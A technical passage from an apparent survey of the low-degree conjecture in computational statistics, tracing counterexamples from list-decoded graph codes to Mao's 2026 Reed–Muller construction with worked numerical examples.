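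Guruswami and Singh (2006), in *Reed Solomon List Decoding*, make the same argument for $N$ pairs and polynomials of degree up to $m$. Each $y$ in $Q$ then counts as degree $m$, because a polynomial of that degree will replace it. If $Q$ has degree $D$ counted this way, it has about $D^2/(2m)$ coefficients, which is enough to satisfy $N$ equations once $D$ reaches about $\sqrt{2mN}$. Any polynomial that fits more than $\sqrt{2mN}$ pairs must then appear as a factor.

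The construction relies on a stronger version by Guruswami and Sudan (1998), in *Improved decoding of Reed-Solomon and algebraic-geometric codes*. They require $Q$ to have a zero of multiplicity $w$ at every pair. This costs $w(w+1)/2$ equations per pair and raises $D$ to about $\sqrt{mN\,w(w+1)}$, but each correct pair now supplies $w$ zeros. The number of correct pairs needed is therefore about

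$$\frac{\sqrt{mN\,w(w+1)}}{w}=\sqrt{mN\left(1+\tfrac1w\right)},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{mN}$ as $w$ grows. With 386,000 pairs and $m=30{,}000$, the simpler version needs about 152,000 correct pairs and the stronger one about 108,000. The 120,000 untouched pairs are enough for the stronger version.

This threshold also explains the degree $n^{1-6\varepsilon}$. For $m=n^{1-6\varepsilon}$, the decoder needs about $\sqrt{nm}=n^{1-3\varepsilon}$ correct pairs, and about $n^{1-2.9\varepsilon}$ survive, which is slightly more. For a million vertices, constant factors matter more than this small gap in the exponents, so the example uses a smaller $m$ than the formula gives.

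### False alarms

The distinguisher tries so many lists that one might produce a good fit by chance in a null graph. Suppose the distinguisher outputs "planted" only when a polynomial fits at least 110,000 pairs. For a fixed list, a fixed polynomial and a fixed set of 110,000 vertices, all the values match with probability $2^{-20\times110{,}000}$, or $2^{-2{,}200{,}000}$.

There are fewer than $2^{800}$ lists, $2^{600{,}000}$ polynomials and at most $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ sets of vertices. The chance of any accidental fit is therefore below $2^{-550{,}000}$, or about $10^{-165{,}000}$. The search over lists adds only 800 to an exponent in the millions, so it barely changes the error rate. The distinguisher achieves strong detection, and every condition of the conjecture holds.

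### The cost of finding the special vertices

List decoding takes polynomial time, so the search over lists dominates the running time. In general there are about $n^{2\log_2 n}$ lists. In the example there are about $n^{40}$, or nearly $10^{241}$, which is too many for anyone to run the algorithm.

This is still far below what the broad form of the conjecture predicts. Because the advantage is zero through degree 29,999, that form suggests an exponent near 30,000, up to logarithmic factors. The actual exponent is about 40 plus a constant for the decoder. The gap widens as $n$ grows, since $n^{0.94}$ divided by any fixed power of $\log n$ eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log n$. Permutation invariance hides the special vertices, but there are only about $2\log_2 n$ of them, so trying all possibilities takes at most quasi-polynomial time.

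Buhai and colleagues reduce the cost further by using data with one bit for every group of $k$ vertices instead of every pair. For $k=3$, each bit belongs to a triple, so a carrier shares 25 triples with two groups of five special vertices, one from each group. That is enough for a 20-bit field element. Two such groups for the point and two for the value make 20 special vertices in place of 40. For general $k$, each group needs only about $(\log_2 n)^{1/(k-1)}$ vertices, and the running time falls to

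$$n^{O\left((\log n)^{1/(k-1)}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly for larger $k$, but for every fixed $k$ it still grows with $n$, so the algorithm never runs in polynomial time. The theorem that Hsieh and colleagues proved concurrently rules out such a counterexample for $k=1$, where the data are a list of bits.

### A polynomial-time version with less symmetry

The search takes much less computation if the special items are of a different kind from the rest. Consider a three-dimensional array of bits with two short sides and one long one, $10\times10\times n$ in the example. The natural symmetry condition allows reordering the items along each side, but not exchanging items between sides. The ten items on each short side now play the role of the special vertices, and only their order is unknown. This leaves $(10!)^2$, or about $10^{13}$, possibilities, compared with about $10^{120}$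 lists in the symmetric version with triples.

In general the short sides have length of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, and the number of orderings grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. A flat table with $2\log_2 n$ rows would not quite work, because the number of ways to order its rows grows faster than any polynomial.

This counterexample rules out a natural extension of the conjecture to rectangular data, which researchers had been using for problems such as the spiked Wishart model and planted cliques in bipartite graphs. It is weaker evidence about those problems themselves. Relabelling hides almost nothing on a side with only $\sqrt{\log n}$ items, but the spiked Wishart model usually has many samples and many coordinates, so relabelling hides a great deal there.

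### From bits to Gaussian data

The counterexample also works for real-valued data with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which Holmgren and Wein had proposed as a repair after refuting the original real-valued conjecture. The real-valued version multiplies each bit, written as $+1$ or $-1$, by the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian. This turns fair coin flips into independent standard Gaussians, so the null distribution is the usual one. Mao traces this trick to a 2014 paper by Klivans and Kothari.

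A product of at most $D$ entries involves at most $D$ signs, and the absolute values are independent of the signs. If every set of $D$ signs is uniform, each such product has the same mean under the planted and null distributions, so the advantage stays zero. The distinguisher takes the sign of every entry and proceeds as before.

Noise flips a sign only when it pushes an entry across zero, which happens with probability about $\sqrt{\delta}/\pi$ at noise level $\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$, about 3.2% of the signs flip, the same fraction as with resampling at a rate of 6.4%. Matching the 1% resampling in the example requires $\delta$ of about 0.00025. This is much lower, but it stays fixed as $n$ grows, and the conjecture was that the problem is hard at every fixed noise level.

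### What the result refuted

Later accounts differ on how far this result refutes Hopkins's conjecture. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* states the polynomial-time version and says that it stood for about seven years before this result refuted it. That goes too far, because the distinguisher runs in quasi-polynomial time, not polynomial time. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) calls the conjecture "weakly refuted", which is more accurate.

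The counterexample refuted the general rule for converting a degree into a running time, which already had less support than the polynomial-time conjecture. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* lists relatively few problems where the rule matches the best known algorithms beyond polynomial time, including variants of sparse PCA and its analogue for tensors. Its author knows of no proof for any of these problems that polynomials of the higher degree succeed where the slower algorithms do. Without such proofs, a failure at lower degree is harder to interpret.

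The counterexample does not give a faster algorithm for sparse PCA or planted clique. Buhai and colleagues argue that for such well-studied problems, decades of failed attempts to improve on the best algorithms may be as strong as any evidence of hardness can be. That evidence does not depend on the low-degree conjecture, so the counterexample does not weaken it. A new and little-explored problem has no such record, and the low-degree calculation may be most of the evidence that it is hard. They advise significant caution in these cases, especially in cryptography.

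Their own construction resembles problems that cryptographers study. In the McEliece cryptosystem, an encryption scheme from 1978, an attacker sees noisy codewords whose positions are in an unknown order. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) bases a watermark for AI-generated text on a related assumption. Christ, Golowich and colleagues take random codewords of a code with large dual distance, shuffle the positions in a secret order, secretly relabel the symbols at each position, and add noise at a constant rate. They conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting strings from random ones.

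The secret relabelling is essential. Christ and colleagues prove that without it, an efficient algorithm can recognise a constant number of shuffled, noisy Reed–Solomon codewords. But any small set of symbols is uniform with or without the relabelling, so low-degree polynomials have zero advantage up to a large degree in either case. A low-degree calculation would therefore have supported both versions equally, including the insecure one. As further evidence for the relabelled version, Christ and colleagues derive it from an older assumption that cryptographers had used for private database queries, and they prove that some simple classes of distinguishers fail.

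### What stayed open

After this result, there was still no known polynomial-time distinguisher for symmetric, noisy binary data. Buhai and colleagues suggested looking for a better error-correcting code for graphs, one whose codewords still look random on every small set of edges but can be list-decoded in polynomial time despite noise and relabelling. They also asked whether adding another natural condition might make the conjecture true while still covering the familiar problems. Their paper does give a polynomial-time distinguisher for fully symmetric matrices, based on the largest eigenvalue, but the conjecture does not apply to these matrices because their entries are not independent under the null distribution.

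## 2022 to 2026: noise-tolerant algorithms that beat low-degree predictions outside the conjecture's conditions

Researchers often rely on the low-degree heuristic for problems that Hopkins's conjecture does not cover. Buhai and colleagues list seven published conjectures that use it to predict hardness for such problems. In each of the four problems below, polynomials fail up to a high degree, but an efficient algorithm succeeds and tolerates some form of noise. Three lack a null distribution with independent entries, and the fourth lacks symmetry.

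### Guessing the root of a tree

In *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials*, Koehler and Mossel (2021) studied how to infer an ancestor's state from its distant descendants, a problem related to reconstructing evolutionary trees. The root of a tree has a random colour. Each child's colour is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on its parent's colour. The task is to guess the root's colour from the colours of the leaves.

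One of their examples has three colours. A vertex of colour 1 gives each child colour 1 or 3, with probability 1/2 each. A vertex of colour 2 gives each child colours 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a vertex of colour 3 always gives colour 2. A grandchild then has colours 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whatever the colour of its grandparent. The colour of any single leaf two or more levels below the root is therefore independent of the root's colour.

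Two grandchildren of the root with the same parent can together reveal information about the root's colour. If the root has colour 1, either both have colour 2 or neither does. If the root has colour 3, exactly one of them has colour 2 with probability $1/2$. To carry information up through another level, each vertex below the root needs at least two informative branches. In a tree with $\ell$ levels below the root, any set of fewer than $2^{\ell-1}$ leaves is therefore independent of the root's colour.

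A polynomial of degree $D$ is a sum of terms that each involve at most $D$ leaves, so in a tree with $\ell$ levels, every polynomial of degree below $2^{\ell-1}$ has zero correlation with the root's colour. With 100 children per vertex and ten levels, there are $N = 10^{20}$ leaves and polynomials fail through degree 511, although $\log N$ is only 46. Koehler and Mossel prove that polynomials fail up to degree $N^c$, for some constant $c>0$, under every colouring rule for which the colour after a fixed number of steps is independent of the starting colour.

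A simple recursive algorithm succeeds. In the example, the share of children with colour 2 is zero, about half or one, depending on the parent's colour. The algorithm uses this share to estimate the colours one level above the leaves, then uses those estimates to repeat the step at the next level up. If noise replaces 10% of the leaf colours with random ones, the three shares become about 3%, 48% and 93%. With 100 children per vertex and thresholds at 25% and 75%, fewer than one estimate in 100,000 is wrong. The next level starts from almost perfect data, so the errors do not accumulate.

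Belief propagation, which passes probabilities up the tree to compute the exact chance of each root colour, is at least as accurate. Low-degree polynomials can usually approximate a fixed number of rounds of belief propagation, but here the number of rounds equals the depth of the tree, which grows with $\log N$.

This is an estimation problem with no null distribution, so Koehler and Mossel measure correlation with the root's colour instead of the low-degree advantage. Comparing a root of known colour with a root of random colour would turn it into a detection problem. But the leaves would then depend on one another under the null, through their common ancestors, so the conjecture would not apply.

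The low-degree prediction also fails in a second version of the problem, where the algorithm sees several colourings of a tree whose leaves are in an unknown order, and the root's colour is biased towards a hidden value. Polynomials of degree $N^c$ still fail, but an efficient algorithm recovers both the tree and the hidden colour. This algorithm uses only averages over the data, so it is a statistical query algorithm. Brennan and colleagues proved a near-equivalence between statistical queries and low-degree polynomials, but it does not apply here, apparently because it requires a condition that independent nulls satisfy and this null does not.

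Kernel ridge regression, a standard learning method, also fails. Koehler and Mossel prove that with a Gaussian kernel it needs more than any polynomial number of examples to predict the root. In a simulation with ten children per vertex, three levels and 2,000 training examples, it did no better than a constant guess, while the recursive algorithm did much better. Kernel regression still failed when each child copied its parent's colour up to about 10% of the time, so the difficulty may not require a rule that completely erases the starting colour. *Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2024) and *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2025) continue this line of work.

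### The largest eigenvalue

People often justify the low-degree method by saying that polynomials of degree about $\log n$ capture spectral methods. For a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix $A$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the trace

$$\mathrm{tr}(A^{2k})=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i^{2k}$$

is a polynomial of degree $2k$ in the entries. It lies between $\|A\|^{2k}$ and $n\|A\|^{2k}$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. Its $2k$-th root therefore overestimates $\|A\|$ by a factor of at most $n^{1/(2k)}$, which is close to 1 when $k$ is a large multiple of $\log n$.

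Whether this is accurate enough depends on the size of the gap the test must detect. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* considers a null matrix with all eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1, and a planted matrix with one eigenvalue at $1+\epsilon$. The trace of the null matrix's $2k$-th power is at most $n$, and the planted eigenvalue alone contributes more than that once $2k>\log n/\log(1+\epsilon)$. For $n=10^6$, this requires a degree of about 145 when $\epsilon=0.1$ and about 13,800 when $\epsilon=0.001$. If the gap shrinks like a power of $1/n$, the degree has to grow like a power of $n$.

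Buhai and colleagues constructed random matrices with such a small gap. Their null matrix is

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,$$

where $m$ is proportional to $n$ and the $u_i$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. In this formula the $\lambda_i$ are random weights. Most are zero, while a share of about $(\log n)^2/n$ are uniform between $-1$ and 0. The null matrix therefore has no positive eigenvalue. The planted matrix has one weight equal to $\lambda^*\approx(\log n)^3/n$, which creates a single positive eigenvalue. A distinguisher computes the eigenvalues and checks their signs. Yet the low-degree advantage tends to zero through degree about $n^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

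For $n=10^6$, ignoring constant factors, about 190 weights are nonzero and $\lambda^*$ is about 0.0026. Dividing $M$ by $n$ and adding the identity matrix gives a largest eigenvalue of 1 under the null and about 1.0026 under the planted distribution. The degree would have to be about 5,200 for that eigenvalue to contribute more to the trace than the other million combined.

Other polynomials have the same problem. The vectors $u_i$ have the same distribution in both cases, so we need only consider sums $q(\lambda_1)+\dots+q(\lambda_m)$ for a polynomial $q$ in one variable. If $q$ has mean zero under the null, the planting changes the mean of the sum by $q(\lambda^*)$. Nearly all the null weights are zero, so $q(0)$ must be small to limit the sum's fluctuations. To rise noticeably between 0 and $\lambda^*$, $q$ must either have a high degree or take large values between $-1$ and 0, and large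 values there would increase the fluctuations again.

The eigenvalue test tolerates the noise used by Buhai and colleagues, who mix the planted matrix with an independent null matrix in any fixed proportion below 1. The null matrix has so few nonzero weights that it barely affects the planted direction, and the positive eigenvalue remains. Independent noise in each entry would be more damaging. By a rough calculation for $n=10^6$, Gaussian noise with a tenth of the variance of each entry would have eigenvalues up to about 0.005, compared with 0.0026 for the planted eigenvalue on the same scale. Null matrices would then have positive eigenvalues too, and the test would fail.

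This example falls outside the conjecture because its entries are dependent under the null, though only weakly, since the correlation between any two tends to zero. The example corrects the general claim that polynomials of degree about $\log n$ capture spectral methods. The argument for that claim assumes a constant-factor gap between eigenvalues, which many standard problems have. When the gap shrinks with $n$, polynomials of that degree can miss a signal that is visible in the largest eigenvalue.

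*Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* (2026) constructs matrices whose eigenvalues, at every noise level, have exactly the same distribution as those of a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries. The low-degree advantage vanishes, but a polynomial-time test based on the eigenvectors still succeeds after a small fixed amount of noise is added. The null entries are independent, so dependence in the null cannot explain why the low-degree prediction fails.

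### A few points on a hidden subspace

In robust subspace recovery, a fraction $\alpha$ of the data points lie on an unknown low-dimensional subspace, the rest are scattered through all $n$ dimensions, and the task is to find the subspace. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, COLT 2026) shows that low-degree polynomials can fail on easy cases of this long-studied problem. Jia and Vijayaraghavan chose the distributions to make polynomials fail, but their algorithms work for any planted distribution that puts enough probability on a subspace of small fixed dimension.

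Each null sample is $X=\lambda g$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector in $n$ dimensions and $\lambda$ is an independent standard Gaussian number. All directions are equally likely, but the lengths, about $|\lambda|\sqrt n$, vary widely. In the simplest planted distribution, each sample is instead the zero vector with probability $\alpha$, so the hidden subspace is the origin.

The distinguisher checks for zero vectors, which never occur under the null. With $n=10{,}000$, $\alpha=1/10{,}000$ and 92,000 samples, a planted data set contains about nine zero vectors on average. The probability that it contains none is about one in 10,000.

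To see why polynomials miss something so obvious, consider a single sample and a polynomial $f$. Adding a constant to $f$ does not change its advantage, so one can assume $f(0)=0$. The gap between the null and planted means is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Qf-\mathbb{E}_Pf=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Qf.$$

A good detector is therefore zero at the origin and takes nearly the same nonzero value on typical null samples. If the samples were ordinary Gaussian vectors, their squared length would work well. In 10,000 dimensions, it has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 71. The random scale $\lambda$ ruins this test because it makes the squared length about $10{,}000\lambda^2$, which lowers the ratio to 0.71.

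Polynomials of higher degree do only a little better. After averaging over $g$, a polynomial in $X$ becomes a polynomial in $\lambda$ alone. Jia and Vijayaraghavan use this to bound the ratio of mean to standard deviation by

$$\left(\sum_{j=1}^k p_j(0)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

for degree $k$, where the $p_j$ are Hermite polynomials, scaled to have variance 1 under a standard Gaussian. This bound grows like $k^{1/4}$ and is still only 4.9 at degree 1,000. A single sample therefore gives an advantage $\delta$ of at most $4.9\alpha$, or 0.00049.

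For $m$ independent samples, the squared advantage is at most $(1+\delta^2)^m-1$. With 92,000 samples, the advantage is at most 0.15 through degree 1,000, even though checking for zeros almost never fails. In general, for any constant $c>0$, if $\alpha=n^{-c}$ and $m=n^c\log n$, the advantage stays bounded through a degree of order $n^c/\log n$. According to the low-degree heuristic, even quasi-polynomial algorithms should then fail.

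Jia and Vijayaraghavan attribute the failure to anti-concentration, the property that no small region contains much of a distribution's probability. Moments are sensitive to a few very large values but much less sensitive to extra points in a tiny region, because a low-degree polynomial cannot have a narrow dip there and stay nearly constant elsewhere. The known polynomial certificates of anti-concentration need a degree that grows at least as fast as $1/\alpha^2$.

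A second construction hides a line instead of a point. With probability $\alpha=1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$, a sample lies exactly on a line through the origin, and the distribution of the other samples compensates so that all moments match those of the null through a degree of order $\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}$. The advantage through that degree is exactly zero for any number of samples. By itself this is weaker evidence of hardness, because the degree is below $\log n$. The proof shows that the compensating distribution exists, without writing it down, by showing that the null moments can change slightly and still be the moments of some distribution.

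To find the line, the algorithm scales each sample to length 1 and outputs "planted" if some pair has a cosine of at least 0.75 in absolute value. Two samples on the line have cosine 1 or $-1$. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, and almost certainly none of the four billion pairs from 92,000 null samples reaches 0.1. For a subspace of fixed dimension $d$, the algorithm checks whether any $d+1$ samples are nearly linearly dependent, which takes polynomial time.

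This algorithm still works if fresh null samples replace any fixed fraction of the data less than 1, although it then needs more samples. It also works if an adversary moves every sample by up to $1/(8(d+1))$ of its length, or about 6% for a line, which is much more noise than lattice basis reduction tolerates. A bound relative to length doesn't allow zero vectors to move at all, so Jia and Vijayaraghavan also allow movements of up to order $\alpha\sqrt n$. No method can tolerate much larger adversarial movements, because about a fraction $\alpha$ of null samples are already that short.

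The second kind of tolerance is small compared with the data. In the numerical example, $\alpha\sqrt n$ is 0.01, while half of the null samples are longer than 67. If measurement error with standard deviation 0.01 affected every coordinate, the zero vectors would have length about 1. More than 700 of the 92,000 null samples are shorter than 1 before the error is added, compared with only nine planted samples. A search for short vectors would therefore fail.

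Jia and Vijayaraghavan note that their lower bound also holds in one dimension, where the role of precision is clearest. The null data are then independent Gaussian numbers, and the planting replaces a few of them with exact zeros. This example satisfies Hopkins's original conditions for real-valued data, including resampling noise, so it refutes that version of the conjecture without an error-correcting code. No test could detect so few zeros after Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is added. In higher dimensions the samples are independent, but the coordinates of each sample share the scale $\lambda$, so the entries of the null are not independent.

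Low-degree polynomials also fail on some problems that researchers believe are hard, where the hidden subspace has dimension $n-1$. Checking groups of $d+1$ samples would not help there, because each group would need $n$ samples. The low-degree calculation therefore gives similar evidence of hardness for an easy problem and for one that nobody knows how to solve. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that statistical query algorithms also fail on the easy problem, since they cannot pick out a few samples.

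### Structured noisy equations

Noisy $k$-XOR is the parity-equation problem from the earlier sections. It has $M$ equations that each involve $k$ of the $N$ unknown bits, and noise flips each right-hand side with probability $\eta$. Researchers have often attributed its hardness to expansion, which means that every small set of equations involves many different unknowns.

Expansion makes low-degree polynomials fail. Suppose every set of $s\le T$ equations involves more than $ks/2$ different unknowns. Those equations have only $ks$ places for unknowns, so some unknown appears exactly once. The left-hand sides therefore cannot cancel, and the advantage is zero through degree $T$. Sum-of-squares relaxations of degree up to a constant fraction of $T$ also fail. Michael Alekhnovich suggested in 2003 that a closely related problem is hard for every expanding system.

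In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou, Rosen and Sudan constructed expanding systems that are easy to solve. They label the equations with all strings $v$ of $r$ bits, so $M=2^r$, and let each unknown appear in exactly those equations whose labels satisfy some set of at most $d$ linear conditions. For example, an unknown might appear where $v_1=1$ and $v_2+v_3=0$ modulo 2. The polynomial

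$$v_1(1+v_2+v_3)\pmod 2$$

equals 1 on these labels and 0 on all others.

Without noise, the list of right-hand sides is the sum of such polynomials, one for each unknown that equals 1. It is therefore the list of values of a single polynomial of degree at most $d$ in $r$ bits, which makes it a codeword of a Reed–Muller code, the family that Mao later used to disprove the polynomial-time conjecture. A decoder removes the errors. It remained to find a system that has this structure and also expands. A 2009 expander construction by Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan has both properties.

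For any chosen constant $a>0$, polynomials of degree up to $N^{1-a}$ have zero advantage on the resulting systems, which suggests a running time exponential in nearly $N$. But the decoder runs in time polynomial in $M$ and tolerates a noise rate of 1/3. It can correct this many errors because they are random. An adversary could make the codeword ambiguous by changing a much smaller share of the bits.

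The number of equations is quasi-polynomial in the number of unknowns, with $\log M$ of order $(\log N)^2$. Błasiok and colleagues also give a version with polynomially many equations, but it depends on an unproved conjecture about Reed–Muller codes and tolerates only a noise rate of $N^{-c}$.

The first version has an independent null and a fixed noise rate, as the conjecture requires, but it is not permutation-invariant, because the decoder has to know which label belongs to each right-hand side. Holmgren and Wein's bit strings also lacked permutation invariance, but this example matters more for cryptography, where researchers have used the hardness of noisy equations on expanders as a security assumption. Błasiok and colleagues point to a 2025 encryption scheme that relies on such an assumption over a larger field. Their algorithm does not break that scheme or solve noisy equations with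 randomly chosen unknowns.

### Algebra, precision and practical data

Only the decoder for structured equations exploits algebra. A system with this structure is unlikely to arise by accident, but a cryptographer might choose one because its expansion is easy to prove. The failure of low-degree polynomials would then give little assurance of hardness unless there were separate reasons to think the equations had no useful algebraic structure.

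The largest-eigenvalue test depends on the sign of an eigenvalue that shrinks as the matrix grows, and ordinary measurement noise would hide that sign. The example is therefore more useful for showing a limit on what low-degree polynomials can compute than for modeling real data.

The subspace algorithms look for nearly parallel samples. This doesn't require the precision needed to find exact zeros, provided that the error in each sample is small compared with its length. A few near-copies in a large collection of otherwise unrelated records would create a similar pattern, and comparing records in pairs is an ordinary way to look for it.

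The algorithm for reconstruction on trees combines many unreliable observations into more reliable ones and repeats this at each level, without algebra or high precision. The proof uses a special colouring rule, but data with a known hierarchy are common, and the simulation suggests that a standard learning method can also miss the signal under less special rules. For a new problem with dependent data, the failure of low-degree polynomials is therefore weak evidence of hardness until someone has also tried pairwise comparisons and estimation in stages.

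## July 2026: the polynomial-time conjecture is disproved

In July 2026, Mao disproved Hopkins's polynomial-time conjecture with random graphs that meet all of its conditions. The null distribution decides each pair of vertices by a fair coin flip, the planted distribution is permutation invariant, and resampling noise acts at a fixed rate. For every integer $r\ge3$, Mao constructs a planted distribution that is exactly $D_n$-wise uniform, with

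$$D_n=c_r(\log_2 n)^{r-1}$$

for some constant $c_r>0$. The low-degree advantage is therefore zero through degree $D_n$. Yet a deterministic test achieves strong detection in $O(n^2)$ steps after the noise has redrawn a small fixed share of the pairs.

The case $r=3$ already suffices, because it gives a degree of order $(\log n)^2$, which eventually exceeds the $(\log n)^{3/2}$ that the conjecture requires when $c=1/2$. A graph has about $n^2/2$ pairs of vertices, so the test takes roughly as long as reading the data. The 2025 distinguisher of Buhai and colleagues needed quasi-polynomial time because it had to guess about $2\log_2 n$ special vertices, which Mao's graphs don't have.

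### Reed–Muller codes and the product rule

A Reed–Muller codeword lists the values of one polynomial in $m$ bits, of degree at most $r$, at all $2^m$ points. All arithmetic is modulo 2. Since a bit equals its own square, no variable appears twice in a monomial, and the number of monomials of degree at most $r$ is

$$\binom{m}{\le r}=\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom mj.$$

With $m=20$ and $r=3$, for example, 1,351 coefficients determine a codeword of 1,048,576 bits. These polynomials take as input hidden bits that the distinguisher never receives, so they are different from the polynomials used as low-degree tests.

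When one multiplies two such polynomials, the degrees at most add up. For example,

$$(x_1+x_2)(x_2+x_3)=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2+x_2x_3.$$

A product of $s$ polynomials of degree at most $r$ therefore has degree at most $rs$, which limits how many such products can be linearly independent. For example, take 100 polynomials of degree 2 in 16 bits. There are 166,751 products of at most three of them, counting the constant 1 as the empty product. All of these products have degree at most 6, and 16 bits have only 14,893 monomials of degree at most 6, so at most 14,893 of the products can be linearly independent, whichever 100 polynomials we choose. Random bits have no such restriction, and Mao's test checks for this difference.

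### Building the graph

Mao assigns a hidden point of $m$ bits to every vertex, where $m$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$, and uses polynomials of degree $r$ in these bits to determine the edges. The hard part is making this structure undetectable from any small set of edges.

The construction starts from polynomials that take the values 0 and 1 almost equally often. The bias of a polynomial $f$ is the average of $(-1)^{f(x)}$ over all points $x$. It is 0 for $x_1$, but $3/4$ for $x_1x_2x_3$, which equals 1 at only one point in eight. Ben-Eliezer, Hod and Lovett proved in 2012 that very few polynomials of degree $r$ have a large bias. For some constant $\beta>0$, at most $2^{(1-\beta)R}$ of the $2^R$ polynomials have an absolute bias above $n^{-3}$, where $R$ is the number of coefficients.

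Let $W$ be a random $K$-dimensional linear subspace of these polynomials. A given nonzero polynomial belongs to $W$ with probability about $2^{K-R}$, so the expected number of nonzero biased polynomials in $W$ is at most about $2^{K-\beta R}$. If $K$ is a small enough fraction of $R$, this expectation tends to zero, so some $W$ contains no biased polynomial except the zero polynomial. Mao fixes one such $W$, whose dimension is still of order $(\log n)^r$.

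Let $f_1,\dots,f_K$ be a basis of $W$. Each point $x$ then has an evaluation vector

$$\phi(x)=(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)).$$

The next step is to find $n$ points such that no small set of their evaluation vectors adds up to zero. Random points almost always work. If the evaluation vectors were perfectly uniform, $w$ of them would add up to zero with probability $2^{-K}$, and the small remaining bias raises this by at most $n^{-3w}$. There are at most $n^w$ sets of $w$ points, so the expected number of sets that add up to zero is at most

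$$n^w2^{-K}+n^{-2w}.$$

For $w$ up to $L=K/(4\log_2 n)$, the first term is at most $2^{-3K/4}$, and the total over all these sizes still tends to zero. Mao therefore fixes points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for which any $L$ of the vectors $v_i=\phi(x_i)$ are linearly independent, where $L$ is of order $(\log n)^{r-1}$.

The graph uses only some of the $2^m$ points. If it used all of them, many sets of 16 vectors would sum to zero when $r=3$, because a polynomial of degree $r$ sums to zero over every affine subspace of dimension $r+1$.

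The edges come from a random alternating bilinear form, a rule that assigns a bit to any two vectors:

$$B(u,v)=\sum_{a<b}M_{ab}\,(u_av_b+u_bv_a)\pmod 2.$$

The bits $M_{ab}$ are independent fair coin flips. With $K=3$, for example, the vectors $u=(1,0,1)$ and $v=(0,1,1)$ give $B(u,v)=M_{12}+M_{13}+M_{23}$. The map $B$ is symmetric and linear in each argument, and $B(u,u)=0$ for every $u$. An edge joins vertices $i$ and $j$ when $B(v_i,v_j)=1$. Randomly relabelling the vertices then makes the distribution permutation invariant.

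Apart from the relabelling, the graph uses only $K(K-1)/2$ coin flips, which is of order $(\log n)^{2r}$. This is far fewer than the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs of vertices whose edges they determine, so the graph as a whole is very far from random.

### Why small sets of edges look random

Suppose someone inspects $t\le L/2$ pairs of vertices. These pairs involve at most $2t\le L$ vertices, so their evaluation vectors $w_1,\dots,w_h$ are linearly independent and extend to a basis of the $K$-dimensional space.

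For any basis, each choice of values on pairs of distinct basis vectors gives exactly one alternating form. A uniformly random form therefore assigns independent fair bits to the pairs $w_p,w_q$ with $p<q$. The $t$ inspected pairs correspond to $t$ different pairs of basis vectors, so their edges are independent fair coin flips. This is true for every labelling of the vertices, so it is also true for a random one.

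To see what linear independence prevents, suppose that $v_1+v_2+v_3=0$. By linearity,

$$B(v_1,v_4)+B(v_2,v_4)+B(v_3,v_4)=0$$

for every form $B$. Before the relabelling, the number of edges from vertex 4 to vertices 1, 2 and 3 would then always be even. Relations of this kind do exist in Mao's graph, because any $K+1$ vectors in $K$ dimensions are linearly dependent. But each of them involves more than $L$ vectors, and noise hides any single relation among so many edges. The test therefore has to use many relations at once.

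### The rank test

The test takes $T$ vertices as anchors, where $T$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$. These can be any vertices, such as those labeled 1 to $T$. For each remaining vertex $j$ that it uses, the test records which anchors are joined to $j$ in a $T$-bit string $y_j$. It then forms all products of at most $s$ bits of $y_j$, including the constant 1, where $s$ is a smaller multiple of $\log n$. These products form one column of a matrix. The test computes the rank of this matrix modulo 2 and outputs "planted" if the rank is far enough below the number of columns.

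Here is a toy version with four anchors, eight other vertices and products of at most two bits. Each of the eight vertices has a different hidden point $(a,b,c)$, and its edges to the anchors are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $a+b+c$:

$$
\begin{array}{l|cccccccc}
1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\
y_1&0&1&0&1&0&1&0&1\\
y_2&0&0&1&1&0&0&1&1\\
y_3&0&0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\
y_4&0&1&1&0&1&0&0&1\\
y_1y_2&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&1\\
y_1y_3&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&1\\
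y_1y_4&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&1\\
y_2y_3&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&1\\
y_2y_4&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&1\\
y_3y_4&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&1
\end{array}
$$

With only the first five rows, the eight columns would be linearly dependent whatever the data. The products add enough rows for the columns to be independent, but every row contains an even number of 1s, so the columns add up to zero and the rank is 7. The rank is below 8 because each row is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in three hidden bits, and only seven monomials in those bits have degree at most 2.

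If noise adds an edge between the first vertex and the fourth anchor, the first column gains a 1 in the row for $y_4$. That row now has five 1s, and the rank rises to 8. One wrong edge can hide a deficit of one, so the real test needs a much larger deficit.

### Full rank under the null

Suppose the test uses 100 anchors, 60,000 other vertices and products of at most three bits. The matrix has 166,751 rows and 60,000 columns. Under the null distribution, each column comes from a random string of 100 bits, and one has to show that the columns are almost certainly linearly independent.

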